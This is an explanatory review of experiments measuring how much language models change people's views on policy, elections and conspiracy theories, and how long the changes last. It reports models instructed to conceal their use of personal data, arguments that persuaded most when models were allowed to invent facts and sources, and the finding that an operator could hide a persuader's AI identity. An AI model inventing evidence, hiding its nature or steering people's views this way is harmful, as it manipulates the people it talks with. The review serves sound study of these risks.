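# How much language models persuade people, and how long the effects last

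## How persuasion is measured, and what was known before language models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether reading a model's arguments, or talking with a model, changes what people think about politics, morality and matters of fact. They measure how much people's views change and, in a few experiments, how much of that change remains weeks or months later.

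Those numbers matter for value-setting procedures, such as public consultations, assemblies or votes, in which a group decides what values or rules an AI system should follow. In 2023, for example, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result.

If conversations with a chatbot can change the views of people who take part in setting rules, whoever writes the chatbot's instructions may be able to influence those rules. The damage depends partly on how long the change lasts. A change of mind that fades within a month can still decide a vote the next morning. A procedure that consults the same people repeatedly over a year is harder to influence, unless someone keeps persuading them.

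### The standard experiment

Most of the studies share one design. A participant, usually someone who answers online surveys for pay, reads a statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. People in the control group have no conversation or chat about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with UK adults, who talked with a model for nine minutes on average.

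Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between the two groups to the conversation, because the groups start out alike in their opinions and everything else, except for chance differences that tend to shrink as the groups grow. The first rating is less essential, but it makes the estimate more precise. People's opinions differ from one another far more than one conversation changes them, so researchers remove most of that variation by subtracting the first rating from the final one or by including it in a regression that predicts the final rating.

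Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "A chatbot should never help anyone break the law, even an unjust law." Half then talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement, and half talk with one about gardening. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the first group averages 61 and the gardening group 51, so the effect is 10 points. A month later the researchers invite everyone back for a follow-up, and 800 people return. These are the averages for those 800:

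| Group | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Gardening conversation | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Effect (difference in points) | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people, which here is 3 points divided by 9, or 33%. Dividing by the full sample's immediate effect of 10 points would give 30%, which is too low because the people who returned had moved a little less to begin with. Ignoring the control group would give 50%, because the persuaded group is still 5 points above its starting point after an original gain of 10. That is too high because 2 of those 5 points are drift that also occurred among people who had only discussed gardening.

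Published retention figures are not all calculated this way. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election and contacted the participants again more than a month later. Their main analysis estimated that 34% of each person's immediate change remained. The figure fell to 25% when they assumed that the 16% of participants who had not come back had returned entirely to their old views. Comparing the randomised groups directly at follow-up gave 26%, though at that sample size they could not distinguish the remaining effect from zero. This figure is the closest to retention as defined above. The 34% estimate is more precise, but it relies on a correlation between two changes in the same person, so it loses some of the protection of randomisation.

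### Points, standardised effects and people who switch sides

Studies of persuasion use different scales, so their effects in points can't be compared directly. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies whose outcomes included five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a plain yes or no. To compare such results, statisticians use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). None of the seven studies reported a standardised effect, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated d from the published averages and test statistics, then corrected it for small samples, which gives a closely related measure called Hedges' g.

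Because d divides the average change by the spread of answers, the same change gives a smaller d on topics where opinions vary more. A ten-point change gives a d of 0.5 where answers have a standard deviation of 20, but 0.33 where it is 30. Some researchers divide instead by the standard deviation of individual changes, which is usually smaller and so gives a larger d for the same change.

A third way is to count the people who cross the midpoint of the scale. This count depends heavily on where people start. A 10-point shift moves every opponent across if they all start at 45, but none if they all start at 20. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported an average AI effect of 13.9 points in their first two experiments, and that 48% of the people who had opposed a stance ended up supporting it after the same conversations.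 The 48% is a raw share, and some people near the midpoint would cross it between two ratings without being persuaded, so it is more informative when compared with the 24–34% whom various groups of human persuaders converted under the same conditions.

An average shift in ratings can also overstate the effect on votes. In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee pointed out that a partisan who moves from 100 to 98 adds to the average effect but still votes the same way. The reply cited a separate question about how people would vote if the election were that day, on which the US conversations had moved choices by roughly 2 percentage points. Which measure matters for a value-setting procedure depends on whether it counts votes or averages ratings, because a shift that changes no one's vote still changes the average.

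### Threats to validity

The most familiar worry is that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The purpose of a persuasion study is not hard to guess, and participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some evidence suggests that the problem is modest. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), summarised in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), found in tests with over 12,000 participants that telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. People eager to please should have been persuaded more once they knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them, although they might also have guessed that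 the researchers hoped the warning would work.

Another check is whether the effect lasts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects which last for months are hard to explain as inattentive or obliging answers, because participants would have to remember which way to slant their answers. This is a good argument for the part of the effect that lasted, which was 1.9 of 12.9 points in their follow-up. It doesn't establish whether the other 11 points were real changes that faded or partly politeness that ended with the session.

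The measured effect also depends on the control group. People in a passive control group do nothing between the two ratings, so the treatment group differs from them both in having read the arguments and in having spent ten minutes typing to a responsive machine. An active control group has a similar conversation on an unrelated, neutral topic, which removes the second difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used an active control throughout. Other studies compare two opposing treatments, which produces larger numbers. In the Canadian experiment of Lin and colleagues, people who talked with a model favouring Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose Carney than people who talked with a model favouring his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The pro-Carney group had moved 5.0 points from its own starting point. The larger figure also includes the rival model's effect in the opposite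 direction.

Attrition is the loss of participants between one measurement and the next. It biases results most when it differs between groups. If a chatbot annoys the people who most oppose its position and they quit, those who remain will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants after the conversation started, and in two of their four experiments the losses differed by group. They therefore calculated Lee bounds, which involves trimming the group with fewer losses until the same share of each group remains. They estimated the effect once with that group's highest scorers removed and once with its lowest scorers removed. The AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero in both estimates. Follow-ups months later lose many more people, so this check matters more for them.

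Almost everyone in these studies is a paid volunteer. Lin and colleagues conceded during peer review that people who join survey panels and choose a study about AI may be easier to persuade than people who do not. An election campaign would also have to get its opponents to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. The objection is weaker for a public consultation on AI, because its participants also volunteer and expect to spend time on the subject, and some are paid.

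A last difficulty is that people's actions may not match the attitudes they report. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, AI conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a neutral chat and support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. Conditions that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This seems to be partly because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

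This gap is a serious problem for predicting elections or donations from attitude studies. It matters less for value-setting, where the procedure usually collects stated views. Turnout is the exception, because someone who used chatbots only to rouse sympathisers could change who takes part in a consultation, and so its result, without changing anyone's mind.

### How far people moved people

Judging whether 3 points or 14 is a lot requires knowing what professional persuaders achieved without AI. The standard reference is Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. During 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, they showed new samples of Americans either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, then asked for their opinions of the candidates. Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements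 and 34,000 people, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. That scale spans 4 points, so the effect equals about 1.2 points out of 100. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of the same size, too uncertain to rule out zero.

Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the contested states, so the averages did not conceal a group of highly persuadable voters. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight errors in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions. One correction is that the largest positive estimate from any single week was 0.43, nearly nine times the average. The paper attributes such swings to chance in samples of one or two thousand. That week alone would have given a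 very different picture of political advertising, which is a reason for caution with any single experiment on AI of similar size.

Studies of real elections find even less persuasion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where advertisements ran, delivered them more than 1.1 million times and measured the Democratic share of the actual vote in each precinct. The effect was small. Their preprint quotes Kalla and Broockman's (2018) conclusion, from experiments with many kinds of campaign contact, that the persuasive effect in general elections is close to zero and that early persuasion has decayed by election day. Still, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) cite research in which small effects per person add up, over a great deal of advertising, to enough to matter in a close race. Their own paper, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, covers 146 experiments by 51 campaigns and finds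 that some advertisements work somewhat better than others, though it is hard to predict which.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimated that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point and concluded that AI persuasion is on a different scale. That holds for many policy questions, where AI effects of about 10 points are common. It is less clear for the US presidential race, where Lin and colleagues found that their models moved preferences by 2 to 3 points, an effect they called not much larger than that of traditional advertisements. The comparison is also uneven, because an advertisement is short and its viewer cannot reply.

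Earlier research did not suggest that machines would be more persuasive than people. Huang and Wang (2023) pooled 121 experiments, with 53,977 participants in total, that compared AI and human communicators. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI changed people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour as much as human communicators did, but changed their intentions less.

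## First tests with written messages and debates, 2023–2024

Two fears dominated discussion of AI persuasion in 2023. The first was that governments that plant covert propaganda abroad could publish far more of it, because language models write fluent text at almost no cost. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Georgetown University, Stanford and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, examined this threat and possible defences.

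The second fear concerned tailoring, which political campaigners call microtargeting. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. A language model could go further and write a different message for every voter. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) wrote in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that combining such models with automatic personality profiling could create a "manipulation machine". In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News).

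Earlier evidence had already cast doubt on the fear about tailored messages. Tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same argument, and the campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested had affected Democrats, Republicans and independents about equally. But hardly anyone had yet measured how a model's arguments affected people's opinions.

### Policy messages and propaganda articles

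Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one message of roughly 200 to 300 words and rated their support again. Some read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models at the time. Others read a message by an ordinary person competing for a $100 prize, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

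The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points, compared with 3.4 and 2.4 points for the human writers' messages. In the third experiment, which had no human writers, the average effect was 3.2 points across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave. About 94% of the people who read a model's message in the assault weapons experiment thought a human had written it.

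In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, Bai and colleagues found that the models' messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. They estimated that someone whose support started at 80 moved about 3 points more than someone who started at 20. Part of the average gain therefore came from people who already supported the policy.

The effects in the propaganda experiment look much larger. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six real articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions. Among people who had read nothing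 on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who had read the original.

That 19-point rise is not comparable with the 2 to 4 points in the policy experiments, because it measures the share of people who agreed, whereas Bai and colleagues averaged ratings. The claims were also mostly factual ones that few readers can have thought about before. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Readers with no prior view have some reason to believe such a claim when it appears in what looks like a news article. The experiment therefore shows how readily people accept new information, but it is a poor guide to how far one article would shift an opinion about values.

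Goldstein and colleagues also estimated the effect of a little human help. Discarding the two of GPT-3's 18 articles that failed to make the intended point raised agreement to 45.6%, and rewriting the prompts in better English raised it to 46.4%. Combining better prompts with the best of the three articles on each topic gave 52.7%, more than the original propaganda. This last figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best articles using the same survey answers that they then averaged, so articles that scored well by chance inflated the result. When Bai and colleagues had people choose the most promising of five model-written messages without seeing any results, the chosen messages did only 0.9 points better than the rest, a difference just small enough to be explained by chance.

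The fear that AI would increase the volume of propaganda has since proved partly right. *Generative propaganda* (2025), a study of a state-backed disinformation site, found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after adopting AI tools.

### Messages tailored to the reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Software passed some of these facts to GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words for that person. GPT-4 was instructed not to reveal that it had any information about them. Each message concerned digital privacy, renewable energy, sanctions on China or support for NATO.

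Most participants (64%) received a message tailored to one to nine true facts about them. Another 16% received a generic message, and 10% received a message tailored to false facts about them, so an elderly Republican might get an argument designed for a young Democrat. The remaining 10% received no message.

| Message | Average effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to true facts | 4.83 |
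| Tailored to false facts | 3.12 |

The difference between the generic messages and the correctly tailored ones was within the range of chance. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Messages tailored to the wrong person were clearly less persuasive, with only half the effect of generic ones. On China sanctions, even the correctly tailored messages did clearly worse than the generic ones, with an effect of 7.3 points against 11.9.

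Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for almost everyone. Or GPT-4 may have had too crude an idea of what, say, a religious Democrat believes, and so relied on a stereotype. If the second explanation is right, better models could still use personal data to persuade more effectively. Teeny and Matz warned against reading the result as proof that AI cannot personalise persuasively, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*.

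Other early results on tailoring were mixed. Simchon and colleagues found a slight advantage for political advertisements that ChatGPT had reworded to suit the reader's personality. Matz and colleagues also reported that tailored messages did better, but according to Bai and colleagues, that study measured how persuasive people judged a message to be, which may differ from how much it changes their minds. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

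### Successive Claude models

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, whose topics were closer to those of a value-setting procedure. The company chose 28 topics on which it expected people to have few settled views, such as online content moderation and the proper use of AI-generated content. One claim was that emotional AI companions should be regulated. The 3,832 participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Either a person or one of five Claude models had written the argument.

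Anthropic sorted its models into small, fast ones and large, capable ones, and in both classes each new generation was more persuasive than the last. The human writers scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the effects. No group rated the same claims twice without reading an argument for them. As a control, Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely moved, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever they read. But ratings of an unfamiliar policy may drift more than ratings of a known fact, and participants may be more willing to please the researchers when they have no strong view. Either problem should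 affect all five models equally, so it should not change their ranking.

Each model's score was an average over four sets of instructions. The set that allowed the model to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall, an early sign that accuracy and persuasiveness might conflict.

The trend across generations raised the question of whether larger models would keep becoming more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly as size increased. Qwen1.5-7B, a small Chinese model, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were probably dozens of times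 its size. The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times larger than the largest in the study would move opinions by less than one additional point.

Much of the larger models' advantage seems to have come from staying coherent and on topic, which the smallest models often failed to do. Once a model could reliably argue coherently for the assigned side, additional size made it little more persuasive. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, since successive Claude models differed in training as well as size. The small gains from size suggest that a single written message has a limited effect, however capable its author. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

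### Debates with GPT-4

Readers of a written message can't raise objections and get replies, so Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate GPT-4 live. Their working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had made the result widely known a year before the journal published it. The working paper covered the first 820 of the eventual 900 participants.

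All of them were Americans whom the researchers had recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Software then randomly chose three things:

- whether the opponent was another participant or GPT-4;
- whether the opponent could see the participant's personal details;
- whether the topic came from a group on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions.

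The researchers held 50 debates for each of the 12 combinations. The 30 topics included keeping the penny in circulation and considering race in college admissions. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, regardless of what the participant believed. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and then had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had debated a human or an AI.

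Salvi and colleagues compared every other kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data about the participant. For each, they estimated the change in the odds that the participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
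| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first of these intervals excludes zero. The human debaters did no better with personal data than without it, though they had only minutes to read and use it.

### What an 81% rise in the odds means

The 81.2% figure is an increase in odds, not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded or the increase in that share. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1 and a 20% chance to odds of 0.25. Here the event is finishing above a given point on the five-point scale, which Salvi and colleagues reversed where necessary so that higher always meant closer to the opponent's side. Debating GPT-4 when it had their personal data multiplied people's odds of this by 1.812, after adjusting for where they started.

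If 50 out of 100 people would finish above some point on the scale after debating a human, 64 would do so after debating GPT-4 (the odds rise from 1 to 1.812, and 1.812 / 2.812 = 64%). If 20 would finish above it after debating a human, the number rises to 31 with GPT-4, and if 80 would, it rises to 88. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from 56 to 72 people in the first example.

The paper's abstract restates the same result as a 64.4% chance that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, leaving out cases in which the two were equally persuasive. Such ties are probably common on a five-point scale, so the 64.4% is not a success rate. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) mistakenly call the 64.4% a success rate and the 81.2% an increase in the probability of persuasion.

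Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis, which they consider statistically less suitable but which is easier to compare with other studies. In this analysis, personalised GPT-4 had an advantage over a human of 0.36 points on the 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 0-to-100 scale, with an interval from 3 to 15.

Unlike the other experiments, this study had no group that skipped the debate, so the 9-point gap measures how much better GPT-4 did than a human opponent. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent's side and towards the side they had been told to argue. Spending ten minutes defending school uniforms, for example, may well persuade someone to support them. Part of the gap therefore comes from participants moving away from their human opponents, and GPT-4 shifted people from their original opinions by less than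 9 points.

Participants recognised GPT-4 in about three out of four debates, and those who thought they had faced an AI agreed with their opponent more. It is unclear whether this belief caused the agreement. People may find it less embarrassing to concede to a machine, or they may have inferred from good arguments that a machine had written them. Adjusting for participants' guesses about their opponent reduced the estimate only to 70.2%. On the topics where opinions were strongest, the estimate was 64.2%, but there were so few debates that the interval ran from a 15% fall to a 216% rise.

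The most quoted conclusion, that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, has not held up. The original paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that figure to a calculation error. The corrected comparison gives 48.7% higher odds with personal data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The experiment doesn't establish that personal data helped, but it could easily have missed a real difference because each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people. The finding that personalised GPT-4 did better than human opponents still stands.

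### Opinions measured once, minutes later

None of these five early studies had a follow-up. Bai and colleagues, Goldstein and colleagues, and Hackenburg and Margetts asked for opinions directly after the message, and Salvi and colleagues asked directly after the debate. Anthropic stated that it had not measured longer-term effects. The results therefore describe people who had the argument fresh in their minds and had heard no reply from anyone else. They cannot show whether an effect disappeared within hours or lasted a year.

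Goldstein and colleagues told participants at the end of the survey that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. This was responsible, but it would have made a follow-up survey hard to interpret, because the results would have reflected the correction as well as the propaganda.

The studies also gave each person a single message or debate on a topic. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that a real campaign could show people many articles making the same point in different words, which might be more persuasive than a single article. By then, other researchers were finding that writing assistants with a built-in slant could shift users' opinions, often without the users noticing, so the concern extended beyond deliberate arguments.

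For a value-setting procedure, these gaps leave the early evidence relevant mainly to a single vote held immediately after people have read the material.

### What became of the findings

In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies, including the experiments of Bai, Goldstein and Salvi. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 estimates of how models compared with human persuaders. The average difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. A difference this small means that the models were about as persuasive as the humans, and doesn't mean that they were unpersuasive.

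Chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the 12 estimates behind the average, so models seem to have done better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the format or the subject explained the differences. None had a clear effect when considered alone. When they put all three into one analysis, conversations appeared far more persuasive than single messages, but GPT-3 models also appeared far more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Twelve estimates are too few to separate so many influences, as the researchers warned.

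Matching humans was also a modest standard, because most of the human persuaders were ordinary people the researchers had paid to write or argue. The models in the pool ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since beaten trained human persuaders in text conversations, so the 2025 average is out of date.

Further evidence gives less reason to fear that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis had used personal data, the debate experiment whose claim about personalisation needed correcting. Dalmiere and colleagues showed 835 Americans texts on ten of the topics where Salvi and colleagues had found the most opinion change. GPT-4's texts, tailored to each reader, changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Because that experiment used written texts, it doesn't directly test the debate result. It also can't show whether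 the tailoring failed or GPT-4's arguments were unpersuasive in general. The most precise estimate comes from the UK conversation experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point.

For people who run consultations on AI, this means that keeping participants' personal details private, though worthwhile for other reasons, would do little to protect the result. Someone who wanted to steer the outcome could give every participant the same generic argument and be almost as persuasive as with tailored ones. But organisers could find, publish and answer one shared argument more easily than thousands of private ones.

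## Dialogues about conspiracy beliefs, 2024–2026

The best-known claim that a chatbot can change minds for months comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. They asked some of the same people about their beliefs again ten days and two months later, which the researchers behind the early tests had not done.

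Costello and colleagues suspected that standard rebuttals of conspiracy theories fail because they miss much of what convinced each believer. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and committed believers often know more supposed evidence than the people who argue with them. A language model can answer whatever evidence a person brings up. Many psychologists had instead expected facts to be almost useless against conspiracy beliefs. On a popular account, these beliefs satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being unusual, which gives believers a motive to ignore evidence.

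### The DebunkBot experiments

Study 1 ran in January 2024. Participants first rated 15 famous conspiracy theories from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then described, in their own words, a theory they found credible and the evidence that led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that the sentence was true. The researchers kept people who had described a conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or above and received an accurate summary. After these and other checks, 774 of the 1,190 people who started the survey remained.

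Software assigned about 60% of the participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The others talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. For people discussing their theory, the model's instructions included the person's theory, reasons and rating, and told the model to persuade them "very effectively" to abandon the belief. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and many of the model's replies were hundreds of words long. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

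In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In Study 2, which had a larger sample and left out the opening list of 15 theories, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in the treatment groups fell by 21% and 19% from its starting level, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 20%. That figure is the drop in the average rating, not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In Study 1, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

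Single written messages about policy had typically moved opinions by only 2 to 6 points. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbot, because Costello and colleagues included only people who started in the upper half of the scale, whose scores could fall further. The chatbot also reduced belief in politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. The effect was smaller when a theory mattered more to the person's view of the world, but belief still fell by 5.8 points among people who gave the highest importance rating. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more.

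The model relied mainly on facts. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of experiments on people. The conversations didn't reduce belief in these true conspiracies, although there were too few cases to conclude much more.

Belief in theories the conversation hadn't covered also fell. Across the 15 famous theories, average belief dropped by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that participants had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. In Study 2, the conversations made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with other believers. Willingness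 to join a protest in support of the theory was already low and didn't clearly change.

### The two-month result

Only Study 1 had follow-ups. Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief in the chosen theory between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. They estimated the change over two months at 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31). About 14% of participants did not complete follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would have been 12.7 points (interval 9.5 to 15.9). The researchers concluded that the effect had persisted "virtually undiminished".

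This is good evidence that much of the effect lasted, but it doesn't establish that all of it did. The near-zero estimate measures how ratings changed over time, not the gap between the two groups. That gap could shrink even if the persuaded people's ratings stayed the same. The researchers had selected people with high initial ratings, some of which were probably high partly by chance, so ratings in the control group would tend to fall.

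Two other figures in the paper allow a rough check of how much of the effect lasted. If the 14% of participants who did not come back had lost the whole effect and the others had lost none of it, the original 16.8 points would have fallen to 14.4. The reported figure is 12.7, which implies that those who came back kept about 88% of the effect. For the famous theories that participants had believed at the start, the gap between the groups was 6.1 points immediately and 5.3 points after two months, which is also about 88%. Neither calculation is precise enough to rule out full retention, and both use numbers that the researchers have since corrected.

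### Errors in the data

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem while an investigation continues. Phelan (2026), writing for the journal's publisher, summarised the reasons in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the paper's values hard to reproduce from the public data. When they investigated, they found that their code had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

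The screening error did not necessarily bias the result. The screening used answers people gave before the conversation, so applying it inconsistently changes who is in the sample without making the two groups different. The effect of the extra rows is harder to judge from the notice because it depends on whether the published calculations included them.

The researchers sent *Science* a new analysis of the raw data and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, 2026) that no finding or conclusion would change, but declined to give details while the journal was reviewing the analysis.

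On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After screening, the corrected samples contain 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original paper had reported 2,190 participants. The archive's summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months.

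However, that summary gives no corrected estimate of persistence and refers readers to a separate package for details. As of early December 2026, the last known notice from *Science* was the expression of concern, so the researchers have vouched for the corrected two-month result but the journal has not yet done so. The public files include the ratings from both follow-ups, so other researchers can calculate the corrected estimate themselves.

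### Replications and the role of facts

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is further evidence that the immediate effect exists, but weaker evidence of its size, because the article gives no effect sizes.

The original team set up a public website, debunkbot.com, which people visited of their own accord. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 61% of those who finished the conversation were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% were equally certain and 17% were more certain. The site had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 17% had become more convinced and how many had just moved the slider a little differently the second time. Its users were mostly well-educated Democrats, and some were evidently joking. Most of its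 more than 30,000 visitors left before finishing.

Several experiments have tried to find out why the conversations work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 in 1,297 participants and found the effect in most of them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, write that such tests show that relevant facts and evidence matter most.

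The identity of the speaker seems to matter less. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced belief among people who thought they were talking to a human expert (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate group in the Netherlands and Germany, went further and concluded that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

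The effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human, so they probably didn't change their minds only because they regarded computers as neutral. An operator could apparently conceal that a persuader was an AI without making it much less persuasive.

### Antisemitic theories

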